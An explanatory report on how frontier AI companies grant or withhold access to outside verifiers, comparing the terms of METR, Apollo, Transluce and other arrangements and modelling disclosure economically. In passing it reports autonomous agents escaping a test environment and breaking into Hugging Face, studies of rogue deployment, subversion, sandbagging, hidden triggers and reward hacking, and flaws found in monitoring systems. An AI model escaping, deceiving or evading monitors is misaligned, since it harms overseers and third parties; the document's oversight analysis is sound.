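# Why AI companies grant or withhold access to outside verifiers

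## Verifiers, access and why companies can refuse

A few private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which researchers call frontier AI. These companies make claims that matter to outsiders, such as that a new model would give little help to someone building a biological weapon, or that staff followed the company's safety policy before a release. Most of the evidence for these claims is in the companies' files and data centers, or in what their employees know. An outside verifier is a person or organization that checks a company's claims or its compliance with a rule, and that the company does not control. Access is what a verifier may see, use, ask and visit, and for how long.

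Some verifiers are nonprofits, such as METR and Redwood Research. Others are businesses, such as Faculty, an arm of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic chose Faculty as the first outside firm to work inside Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models for their governments. AI has no international inspectorate so far, though a treaty could create one.

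Terms in this field are used loosely, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes clearer definitions. It defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a company's figure for training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. Evaluation is measuring or analyzing a system or the organization that runs it. An audit is a systematic examination that can draw on both, and it covers the company's records and activities as well as its models.

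A verifier needs a standard to check the evidence against. Often that is a safety claim, such as OpenAI's claim that training did not reward its models for working against their developers. It may also be the company's own policy. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that verifiers inside a company could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether it follows the practices it professes, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The standard can also be a legal duty, such as reporting serious incidents. Limits on training or computing power under an international agreement could also be a standard, but they are still hypothetical. Amodei has suggested a "speed limit" on AI systems that build their own successors and compared it to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió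 lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). He called it just on the edge of the possible.

### Levels of access

How much a verifier can find out depends on how much access the company gives it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level specifies how deeply verifiers can probe a model, what the company tells them about it and how much time they get. The scheme doesn't cover staff interviews or data center visits, so the table extends it to include them.

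| What the verifier can do | A question this can answer | Level in Charnock and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query a released model | Does the product on sale refuse to help plan a cyberattack? | Below AL1 |
| Test an unreleased model with its safeguards off | How much could it help an attacker who got past the safeguards? | AL1 |
| Read the model's raw reasoning | Did it fail a test for lack of skill, or hold back? | AL1 |
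| Train the model further on the verifier's own data | Does a little training bring out a skill that ordinary questions missed? | AL2 |
| Examine the model's weights and inner workings | Is there a hidden trigger that changes its behavior? | AL3 |
| Read internal records and interview staff | Did the company follow its own policy before the release? | Some records at AL3; interviews outside the levels |
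| Visit a data center | Do the chips, and the power they draw, fit the training run the company declared? | Outside the levels |

At AL1 the verifier has black-box access: it can send inputs and read outputs, but it can't see what happens in between. The company supplies versions of the model that it has not trained to refuse, and it shows the verifier the chain of thought, which is the working the model writes out before it answers. AL2 adds grey-box access, a partial view of the inside. The verifier can retrain the model on its own data and read the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. AL3 adds white-box access. The verifier can see the values the network computes while processing an input, and the signals that show how changing its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) would alter the result. The company also hands over its rules on which employees may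 use which systems and full reports of its own tests.

All three levels assume at least 20 business days of testing. Outside evaluators had only one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have given anyone more than 20 business days. They still matched AL1 to "best practice", so their lowest level partly describes what they want companies to provide. In January 2026, they also knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. That may be changing. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI has since engaged the firm Goodfire to analyze the internals of its models.

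Deeper access helps with some audit questions more than others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model's internals the auditor could read, how many queries it could send and how large the auditor was. For estimating whether a model treats two groups differently, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access. Deeper access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off a model's response to one input as its response to another. For detecting lies by four large language models, going from no readable hidden layers to one made the crucial difference. The fairness and passing-off tests used small classifiers that the researchers had trained, so the exact amounts may not hold for a frontier model. But the passing-off result is directly relevant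 to verification, because a verifier who sees only outputs has to trust that they came from the model in question.

A verifier cannot learn from the model alone whether managers overruled a safety team, or whether a company uses a risky system internally without releasing it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to see governance records and how computing power is allocated, and to interview staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said of employees that "they tell you what you're missing". A visit to a data center would matter mostly for checking limits on computing power, because a verifier who reads only paperwork depends on the company's own count.

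An embedded evaluator, which OpenAI calls an "embedded assessor", is an outside verifier who works on the company's premises and systems for weeks or months. In Amodei's version, the evaluators get a desk, a badge, company computers and permissions like those of the company's own risk teams. In March 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) still described on-site evaluation as the preferred format but not yet a feasible one. By the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood each had a researcher at OpenAI, working under escort on devices that never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Being embedded does not determine which of the rows in the table the evaluator can access.

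### Consent and the law

Most of the access that AI verifiers have had so far has been voluntary, meaning that the company could lawfully have refused it. Even the government institutes have relied on voluntary access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both bodies as voluntary. In September 2026 executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". That pledge is also voluntary, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes, and the signatories left open how the reviews should work.

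One-off contracts that the public rarely sees usually set the terms of access. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can use these contracts to influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Verifiers also depend on companies for more than money. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but companies still provide the access and model usage it needs. This gives a verifier a reason to stay on good terms with the company it checks. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has drawbacks.

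The law requires AI companies to disclose some information, but does much less to make them admit outside verifiers. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", a category that Goyal and colleagues show is narrow. An incident qualifies only if it involves death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation. In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but this did not trigger mandatory reporting. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency measures. Such measures require a company to submit information in writing, but the company still chooses the evidence, and no outsider comes in to check it.

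Duties to undergo an audit are rarer. Goyal and colleagues cite recent laws in New York City, California and the European Union as signs of momentum toward required audits and related assessments, but in US federal law, audit duties for frontier companies remain proposals. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI accept that outside evaluators need "appropriate" access, but the Code leaves open what counts as appropriate. Legislatures can compel much deeper access to technology companies, as the EU has done with the largest online platforms. Tlaie and Farrell note that its Digital Services Act requires these platforms to undergo audits and give auditors source code and all the data relevant to the audit.

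Investigators and courts can also force a company to hand over documents. The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI labs, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and California has sued OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Investigators and courts usually use these powers after something has gone wrong, and only on the matters in dispute, so the powers are a poor substitute for a verifier who can examine a training run in progress.

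International agreements face the same obstacle, because a treaty binds the states that sign it, while a limit on AI training would concern machines and records that belong to private firms. Under SALT, the missiles belonged to the two governments, and each side could count the other's silos from satellites. A satellite can pick out a large data center and give some idea of its size, but it cannot show what the chips inside are computing. To learn that, an inspector needs access to the operator's logs, engineers or machines. A government that signs therefore has to bind its companies to the agreement by statute, license or contract. Until it does, inspectors need the company's permission to enter, and where a developer rents its computing power from a cloud company, they may need permission from both.

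In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in an open letter that the world lacks the tools to pace AI development, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. Mowshowitz reprinted the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. If governments do agree on limits, their inspectors will probably start with the methods verifiers have tried out at companies that let them in.

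### Entry, sight and publication

When AI companies announce "access", they tend not to distinguish between three decisions: whether to let a verifier in, whether to show it the material that would settle the question, and whether to let it publish its findings. A company can let a verifier in but withhold that material or permission to publish.

The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach shows that verifiers can be let into a company without being shown all the records they need. OpenAI let three researchers work at its offices for six days, but their seven questions were agreed in advance and they could not query the main model involved, as Goyal and colleagues describe. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps, according to Reuters. The researchers praised the access they eventually got, but they got the fuller records because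 they noticed the gaps, and verifiers can't count on doing that. Talking to staff can help, which is why critics objected when OpenAI's embedded program of November 2026 limited conversations to pre-approved employees and excluded the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to others and that no standards for such work exist yet, Boise State Public Radio reported.

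Even when verifiers have good access, the public may not see everything they find. METR and Redwood had what they called "a deep level of access" during their summer stay at OpenAI, and they found several new vulnerabilities in its monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report. According to CNA, the public got a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. OpenAI said it had since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

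A publication right lets the verifier release findings without the company's approval, while a redaction right lets the company first remove specified information from the verifier's report. Amodei promised evaluators publication "without editorial control", but two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that in early October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text.

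Redactions can be legitimate. Brundage and colleagues themselves propose that the public should sometimes get a summary while boards, executives and in some cases regulators read the whole report. Readers need to know whether the missing part would have changed the conclusion. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of AI agents inside four companies, METR stated that nothing the companies had redacted was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. For the summer review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood had no right to disclose the redactions on their own authority.

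## What AI companies have opened so far

Outside verifiers started by testing AI models shortly before release. Since 2025, a few have also read internal records, interviewed employees and worked in company offices. The best-documented cases are at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### From testing models to reading records

METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. Its first published tests, of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, date from March 2023. The team had limited access. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes ARC's caveat that before anyone could reliably judge the GPT-4 that OpenAI launched, ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples the tester chooses. In December 2023 the team announced its new name and said it was becoming a separate nonprofit, according to METR's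 *Updates*. Companies gave it some non-public access and computing credits, but it still had no formal arrangement that committed them to letting it test their next models.

Critics complained in 2024 that AI companies hardly used outside evaluators. They granted that deep access might be a hard engineering problem, but said a company could surely let evaluators query an unreleased model, both in the form customers would get and in a form without safeguards. Anthropic said it had to provide significant science and engineering support to work with METR.

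Governments got somewhat firmer promises. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next frontier model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed agreements with the institute that August. In July 2025 the institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), worked on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI had early access to the product and attacked it after release to test its security. OpenAI reported that CAISI found two security holes and combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, which let an attacker take over the agent's session in about half of attempts. Such access gives the company free expert help with a product it wants to sell, without requiring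 it to show anyone its records.

By 2025 OpenAI was using several outside testers for a single release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a collection of companies' answers about their safety practices, lists the testers OpenAI named for its reasoning model o3: the US and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. They received early checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through development) and the final launch candidates, whereas ARC had lacked the final version in 2023. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that outside teams tested GPT-5 on long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, was also working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind by December 2024 and starting work with Amazon and Microsoft, according to its *18 Month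 Update* (2024).

Anthropic began to open its records when METR (2025) reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. In March 2026, a METR staff member finished three weeks of test attacks on part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents.

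Such reviews can still leave much of the evidence unpublished. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on internal tests, a survey of how staff used the company's models, and monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, but it only summarized the results. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects. It said in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out.

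### The Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all opened their internal use of AI to the same outside verifier, METR, for its Frontier Risk Report, which covers February 16 to March 16 and came out in May. METR investigated whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but lacked the means to make it highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

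Each company let METR use its then most capable internal model and read that model's raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the model could do, how employees used and monitored AI, and how quickly the technology was progressing. An evaluator who tests only models about to be released learns little about this.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version, which the companies had no right to approve. METR sent them a draft one week before publication to give them notice, and made minor changes for accuracy or to add information. It called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain evaluation reports for approval.

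METR also listed the pilot's weaknesses. A company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether any company besides the four named in the report started and dropped out. Companies could redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The report omits several details that supported its main claims, without noting the omissions.

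METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced the pilot's design and some of METR's judgments. The report is therefore better evidence about the industry than about any one company. METR tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026.

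### Two visits to OpenAI

METR and Redwood accepted weaker publication rights in return for deep access when they tested OpenAI's monitoring system from July 21 to August 11. Their two researchers could use internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. In some earlier evaluations, outside testers could disclose what a company redacted. METR and Redwood gave up that right for this pilot but said they expected more transparency in future ones, according to CNA.

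OpenAI at first offered the researchers investigating the Hugging Face breach only two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment and reliability they described as significantly worse than those of human researchers. When a company opens a very large set of records for only a few days, the verifier may not be able to read enough of them.

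### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture six days after Amodei promised embedded evaluators in his essay of September 12. Faculty is to test the safeguards on Anthropic's models, check whether the models behave as intended, and red-team them, which means trying to make them misbehave. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic promised access "comparable to an employee's", including the chance to watch models during training and speak directly to employees, but said the exact details were still being worked out.

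Anthropic pays for this work directly, although it said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. In December 2025, Accenture had already announced a joint business group with Anthropic, Claude training for about 30,000 of its employees, and plans to give tens of thousands of its developers Claude's coding tool.

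On the day of the September announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators independent. They said an evaluator should have no other significant business with a frontier AI company and should accept no payment that depends on its findings. A fixed fee could meet the payment condition, but Accenture's joint business group seems to conflict with the condition on other business. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has also questioned METR's independence, pointing to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

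On October 15 Anthropic set out three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can still require redactions. The top tier adds access like an employee's, and METR was the only evaluator in it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic described its other partnerships as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. So a month after the Accenture announcement, Accenture did not yet have the access Anthropic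 had promised.

Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on the risk of models acting against their developers' wishes. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the network) are off limits. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for other developers, but says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the question really calls for them. The six may not share what they learn even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

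Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. CNA's source said Anthropic had become more open during the negotiations.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank has to accept the examiners its regulator sends, while Anthropic chose METR and negotiated the terms.

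### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each with its own subject and terms. It called the agreements the first phase of its embedded assessments.

Apollo will look for subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. It will check four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo had argued in a post of October 1, listed in Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), that embedded evaluators need "persistent, deep access" to verify such claims. The pilot will last four months. Apollo's staff will be able to query intermediate versions of models and see records of what training rewarded, but only for agreed claims,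 models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

The agreement also limits how Apollo can use what employees tell it. Apollo may not publish information from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes. Boise State Public Radio reported that the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on the approved list, so an employee with something awkward to report would have to do it with the company's knowledge.

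METR will study OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Within that run, METR will decide what to search for and which experiments to try, so it has more freedom than a fixed list of questions would allow. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, however, that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR said then that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. OpenAI has also reached a preliminary agreement with METR on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

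Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, details the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It will examine whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which is when a model earns its reward through a shortcut its developers did not intend. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. By contrast, a company could have left METR's Frontier Risk Report pilot early without public notice.

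A second term, however, bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though Transluce will study at least one. The public will therefore learn only about models that OpenAI has already released. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of models and monitor training runs. It plans to publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is less clear which of OpenAI's public claims Goodfire would check.

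### The terms compared

The first table sets out what each verifier may see. "Not given" means that the named source does not state the term.

| Arrangement | Duration and people | Open | Closed | According to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at four companies (Frontier Risk Report) | February 16 to March 16, 2026; number of people not given | Best internal models with raw reasoning; information on internal AI use and monitoring | Not given | METR |
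| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | July 21 to August 11, 2026; two people | Internal code, documentation, some technical staff | Work without an escort or on the evaluators' own devices | CNA |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Announced in September 2026; number of people not given | Models in training, development decisions and employees, as promised | Details unsettled | ITPro |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of one chapter; number of people not given | Material for a narrow investigation | Not given | CNA |
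| METR at Anthropic | From October 2026, end date not given; six people | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk teams | Customer data, legally privileged material, most details of model architecture | Clubic |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months; six people | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data, flagged behavior | Employees OpenAI has not approved; material withheld for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | UA.News |
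| METR at OpenAI | Not given | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Other training runs, in the first phase | Mowshowitz |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026; number of people not given | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Anything more, unless OpenAI agrees | Transluce |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not given | Model internals and training runs | Not given | Mowshowitz |

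The second table covers money, staff, publication and disputes.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who approves the verifier's staff | Publication and redaction | Appeals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at four companies | METR takes no payment | Not given | METR publishes; each company decides which of its non-public information may appear | Not given |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR takes no payment; Redwood not given | Not given | Broad public summary; OpenAI may redact, and the evaluators may not disclose the redactions on their own | Not given |
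| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not given | Not given | Anthropic must approve publication | Not given |
| METR at Anthropic | METR takes no payment | Not given | No veto; Anthropic may require redactions in narrow categories | METR may criticize redactions publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Not given | Not given | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
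| METR at OpenAI | METR takes no payment | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | OpenAI | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models | OpenAI executives, then the Safety and Security Committee |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not given | Not given | Goodfire publishes some findings | Not given |

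### OpenAI's pledge and its program

In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, but the November agreements provide less. Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, and METR's first assessment covers a single training run. An employee on a safety team can pursue a suspicion across projects and ask whoever knows the answer, while these assessors would first need OpenAI's agreement.

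Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, who objected to the lack of access to internal messages, also said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, argued that an independent investigation would not let the company decide so much of what assessors examine or set different terms for each of them. The complaint about different terms is weaker, because a team that studies a network's internals may need few interviews, while a team that checks compliance may need many. Company control over the scope is more serious, because even good assessors could miss a problem that falls outside it.

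Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, defended the program, saying assessors would get some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use, chosen because they are the most important for checking key safety claims. ITPro quotes the company as saying this would help assessors find failures it had not anticipated. In a statement to NPR, which Boise State Public Radio carried, OpenAI also said it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that they can ask it for a statement about things they have learned informally.

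OpenAI's argument that embedded evaluation has no standards yet is only partly convincing. METR had published proposals for embedded evaluation in October, and Transluce will document its conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Anthropic had given six outsiders much broader access a month earlier. The lack of settled standards can explain why OpenAI started small, but there were even fewer precedents when Altman made his promise.

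Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because the partners were credible and OpenAI was not forced to sign. He also thought OpenAI appeared to be retreating from Altman's promise, since its announcement cited the White House accord and left the promise out. He hoped he was wrong and that the pilots would lead to more. That hope has some basis, as OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, though they have not settled the details. When Mowshowitz reviewed the program on November 28, he described the same terms as those of November 16.

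### Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Google and Meta have given METR access to internal models and information at least once, for the Frontier Risk Report. METR also names Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among its partners in piloting risk assessments. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was not one of the four companies in the report, but METR says it has provided access and free model usage.

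Companies have taken part unevenly in METR's evaluations. METR's list of published work has 12 entries for evaluations of particular models done in partnership with the developer, all of them on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. METR uses "partnership" for both the informal tests of 2023 and later reviews that drew on internal records, so a company's number of partnerships is a poor measure of how much access it gave.

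In 2025 METR published three evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, and marked each one "No company involvement". It did not need the companies' consent, because both publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. With open weights, a verifier can run some of the deepest tests in Charnock and colleagues' scheme, which closed companies seldom permit. But the verifier can't learn from the weights which internal warnings the developer received or what its unreleased models can do. METR's list covers only its own work, so Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers may have given other verifiers access that the list does not show.

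### Data centers

As reported, none of the arrangements above includes a data center inspection. The verifiers have worked with models, code, documents and monitoring records, and those on site have worked in offices. A company could still have let an outside verifier inspect a data center under another agreement or without announcing it.

Employee-like access would not necessarily let an outside verifier confirm how much computing power a training run used. METR's team at Anthropic might find internal records of it, but those would still be the company's own figures. The terms AI companies have negotiated so far offer little guidance on how an inspector could check such figures on site.

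## Reputation as a reason to open up

An AI company can easily announce that its new model is safe even if it isn't, and most people can't tell whether the claim is true. If an outside verifier examines the evidence and confirms the claim, people who couldn't check it themselves have a reason to believe it. The company then gains a reputation for safety, which benefits it if those people treat it better as a result. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says it invited experts to test its models partly to "foster trust" in its evaluations and safeguards.

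The value of that reputation depends on who believes the claim. Customers can switch to a rival or write safety conditions into their contracts. Investors can hold back money or ask for better terms. Employees can quit, and recruits can turn down offers. Employees also see some of the evidence themselves, so a claim that outsiders find plausible may look false to them. The public has less direct power, but it can influence companies through the press, juries and elections. Governments can buy, license, investigate and legislate, which gives companies reasons to open up besides being believed.

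These audiences also care about different harms. A customer mostly wants to know about the product on sale, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup. A ChatGPT subscriber could reasonably conclude that the breach had little to do with the product they use. Many of the disasters that frontier verifiers look for would mainly hurt people who never bought anything from the company, so customers have little reason to pay extra to prevent them. A reputation for this kind of safety probably matters more to employees, the public and governments.

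### Why silence should look like bad news

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, separately explained why sellers might reveal the quality of their goods even if no law required it. In the basic version of the argument, a seller knows the quality of its goods and can disclose it for free. It may keep quiet, but anything it discloses is true, because buyers can check it or the law punishes fraud. Buyers wonder why a seller would keep quiet.

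Suppose AI companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and an audience values each company at the score it expects that company to have. If nobody discloses, the audience expects the average, 50, from everyone. Every company above 50 would then gain by proving its score. Once those companies have disclosed, the silent ones score between 0 and 50, so the audience expects 25 from them. Now the companies between 25 and 50 gain by disclosing, and the average of the rest falls to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every company except the worst has a reason to disclose.

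If AI companies behaved this way, outsiders wouldn't need a law to get access, because any company that refused would reveal that it was the worst. In practice many companies refuse, and they don't all look equally bad. Two later papers help explain why.

### Why unravelling stops

In *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), Robert Verrecchia added a disclosure cost, which is what a company loses by revealing information, even if the information reflects well on it. For example, an AI company might lose a technical lead if rivals learned how it trains its models.

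A company with safety score q that discloses ends up with q − c, where c is what it loses by disclosing, measured on the same scale as safety. If every company below some cutoff t stays silent, the audience expects a silent company to have a score of t/2. A company at the cutoff must do equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

With a cost of 10, unravelling begins as before. While the audience expects 50 from everyone, companies above 60 gain by disclosing. The silent companies then average 30, so those above 40 disclose too. The next cutoffs are 30 and 25, and later ones approach 20. A company at 20 would keep 10 after paying the cost, the same as the audience expects from a silent company.

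| Disclosure cost | Companies that disclose | Share of all companies | Score the audience expects from a silent company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | All but the worst | Practically all | 0 |
| 10 | Those above 20 | 80% | 10 |
| 30 | Those above 60 | 40% | 30 |
| 50 or more | None | 0% | 50 |

When the cost is 30, a company at 55 stays silent even though it is safer than average, and the audience can't distinguish it from a company at 5. Silence is still somewhat bad news, since the audience expects a silent company to be at 30, compared with an average of 50 for all companies. A refusal therefore gives outsiders some evidence that a company is less safe than average, but doesn't prove it.

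The cutoff also depends on how much the audience cares about safety. If each point of safety the audience believes in is worth half as much to the company, the same cost counts double, so a cost of 10 produces a cutoff of 40 instead of 20. A fairly safe company can therefore stay silent because its audience is indifferent, even when the cost of disclosure is low.

Ronald Dye found another reason for silence in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). In his model, disclosure is free, but outsiders don't know whether a company has anything to disclose. Suppose half of all companies have no evidence about their safety and can't prove that they have none. On the same scale, companies whose evidence puts them below about 41 stay silent, because outsiders can't distinguish them from companies with no evidence and judge both groups by their average. If only one company in ten has no evidence,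 the cutoff falls to about 24.

This ambiguity is common in frontier AI because many tests are new or unused. One example is the human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on how much a model helps people cause harm. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that none of the nine companies it graded had run one on the flagship models it examined. A company that publishes no result from such a trial may well not have run one.

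Confidentiality terms can create the same ambiguity about tests that did take place. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published, confidential information includes a tester's work on unreleased models and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI publishes summaries of many outside tests, and some testers publish their own reports. But when neither has published anything, an outsider may not know whether a tester found a problem, found nothing or never tested the model.

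### Opening up before knowing the result

In these models, a company knows its evidence before deciding whether to disclose it. Admitting a verifier is riskier, because the company has to decide before it knows what the verifier will find.

If a company knows no more about its safety than its audience does, it can't expect inviting a verifier to improve its reputation. A good finding would raise the audience's estimate of its safety and a bad one would lower it, but on average the estimate would stay the same, and the company would have paid for the visit. To expect a gain in reputation, the company must have reason to expect a better result than its audience does, or be able to fix what the verifier finds. Some audiences may also value certainty for its own sake. When the company knows more than its audience, the invitation can be informative even before the verifier finds anything, because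 a company that suspects trouble has more to lose by sending it. A warranty works similarly, since it costs more to a seller whose goods often break.

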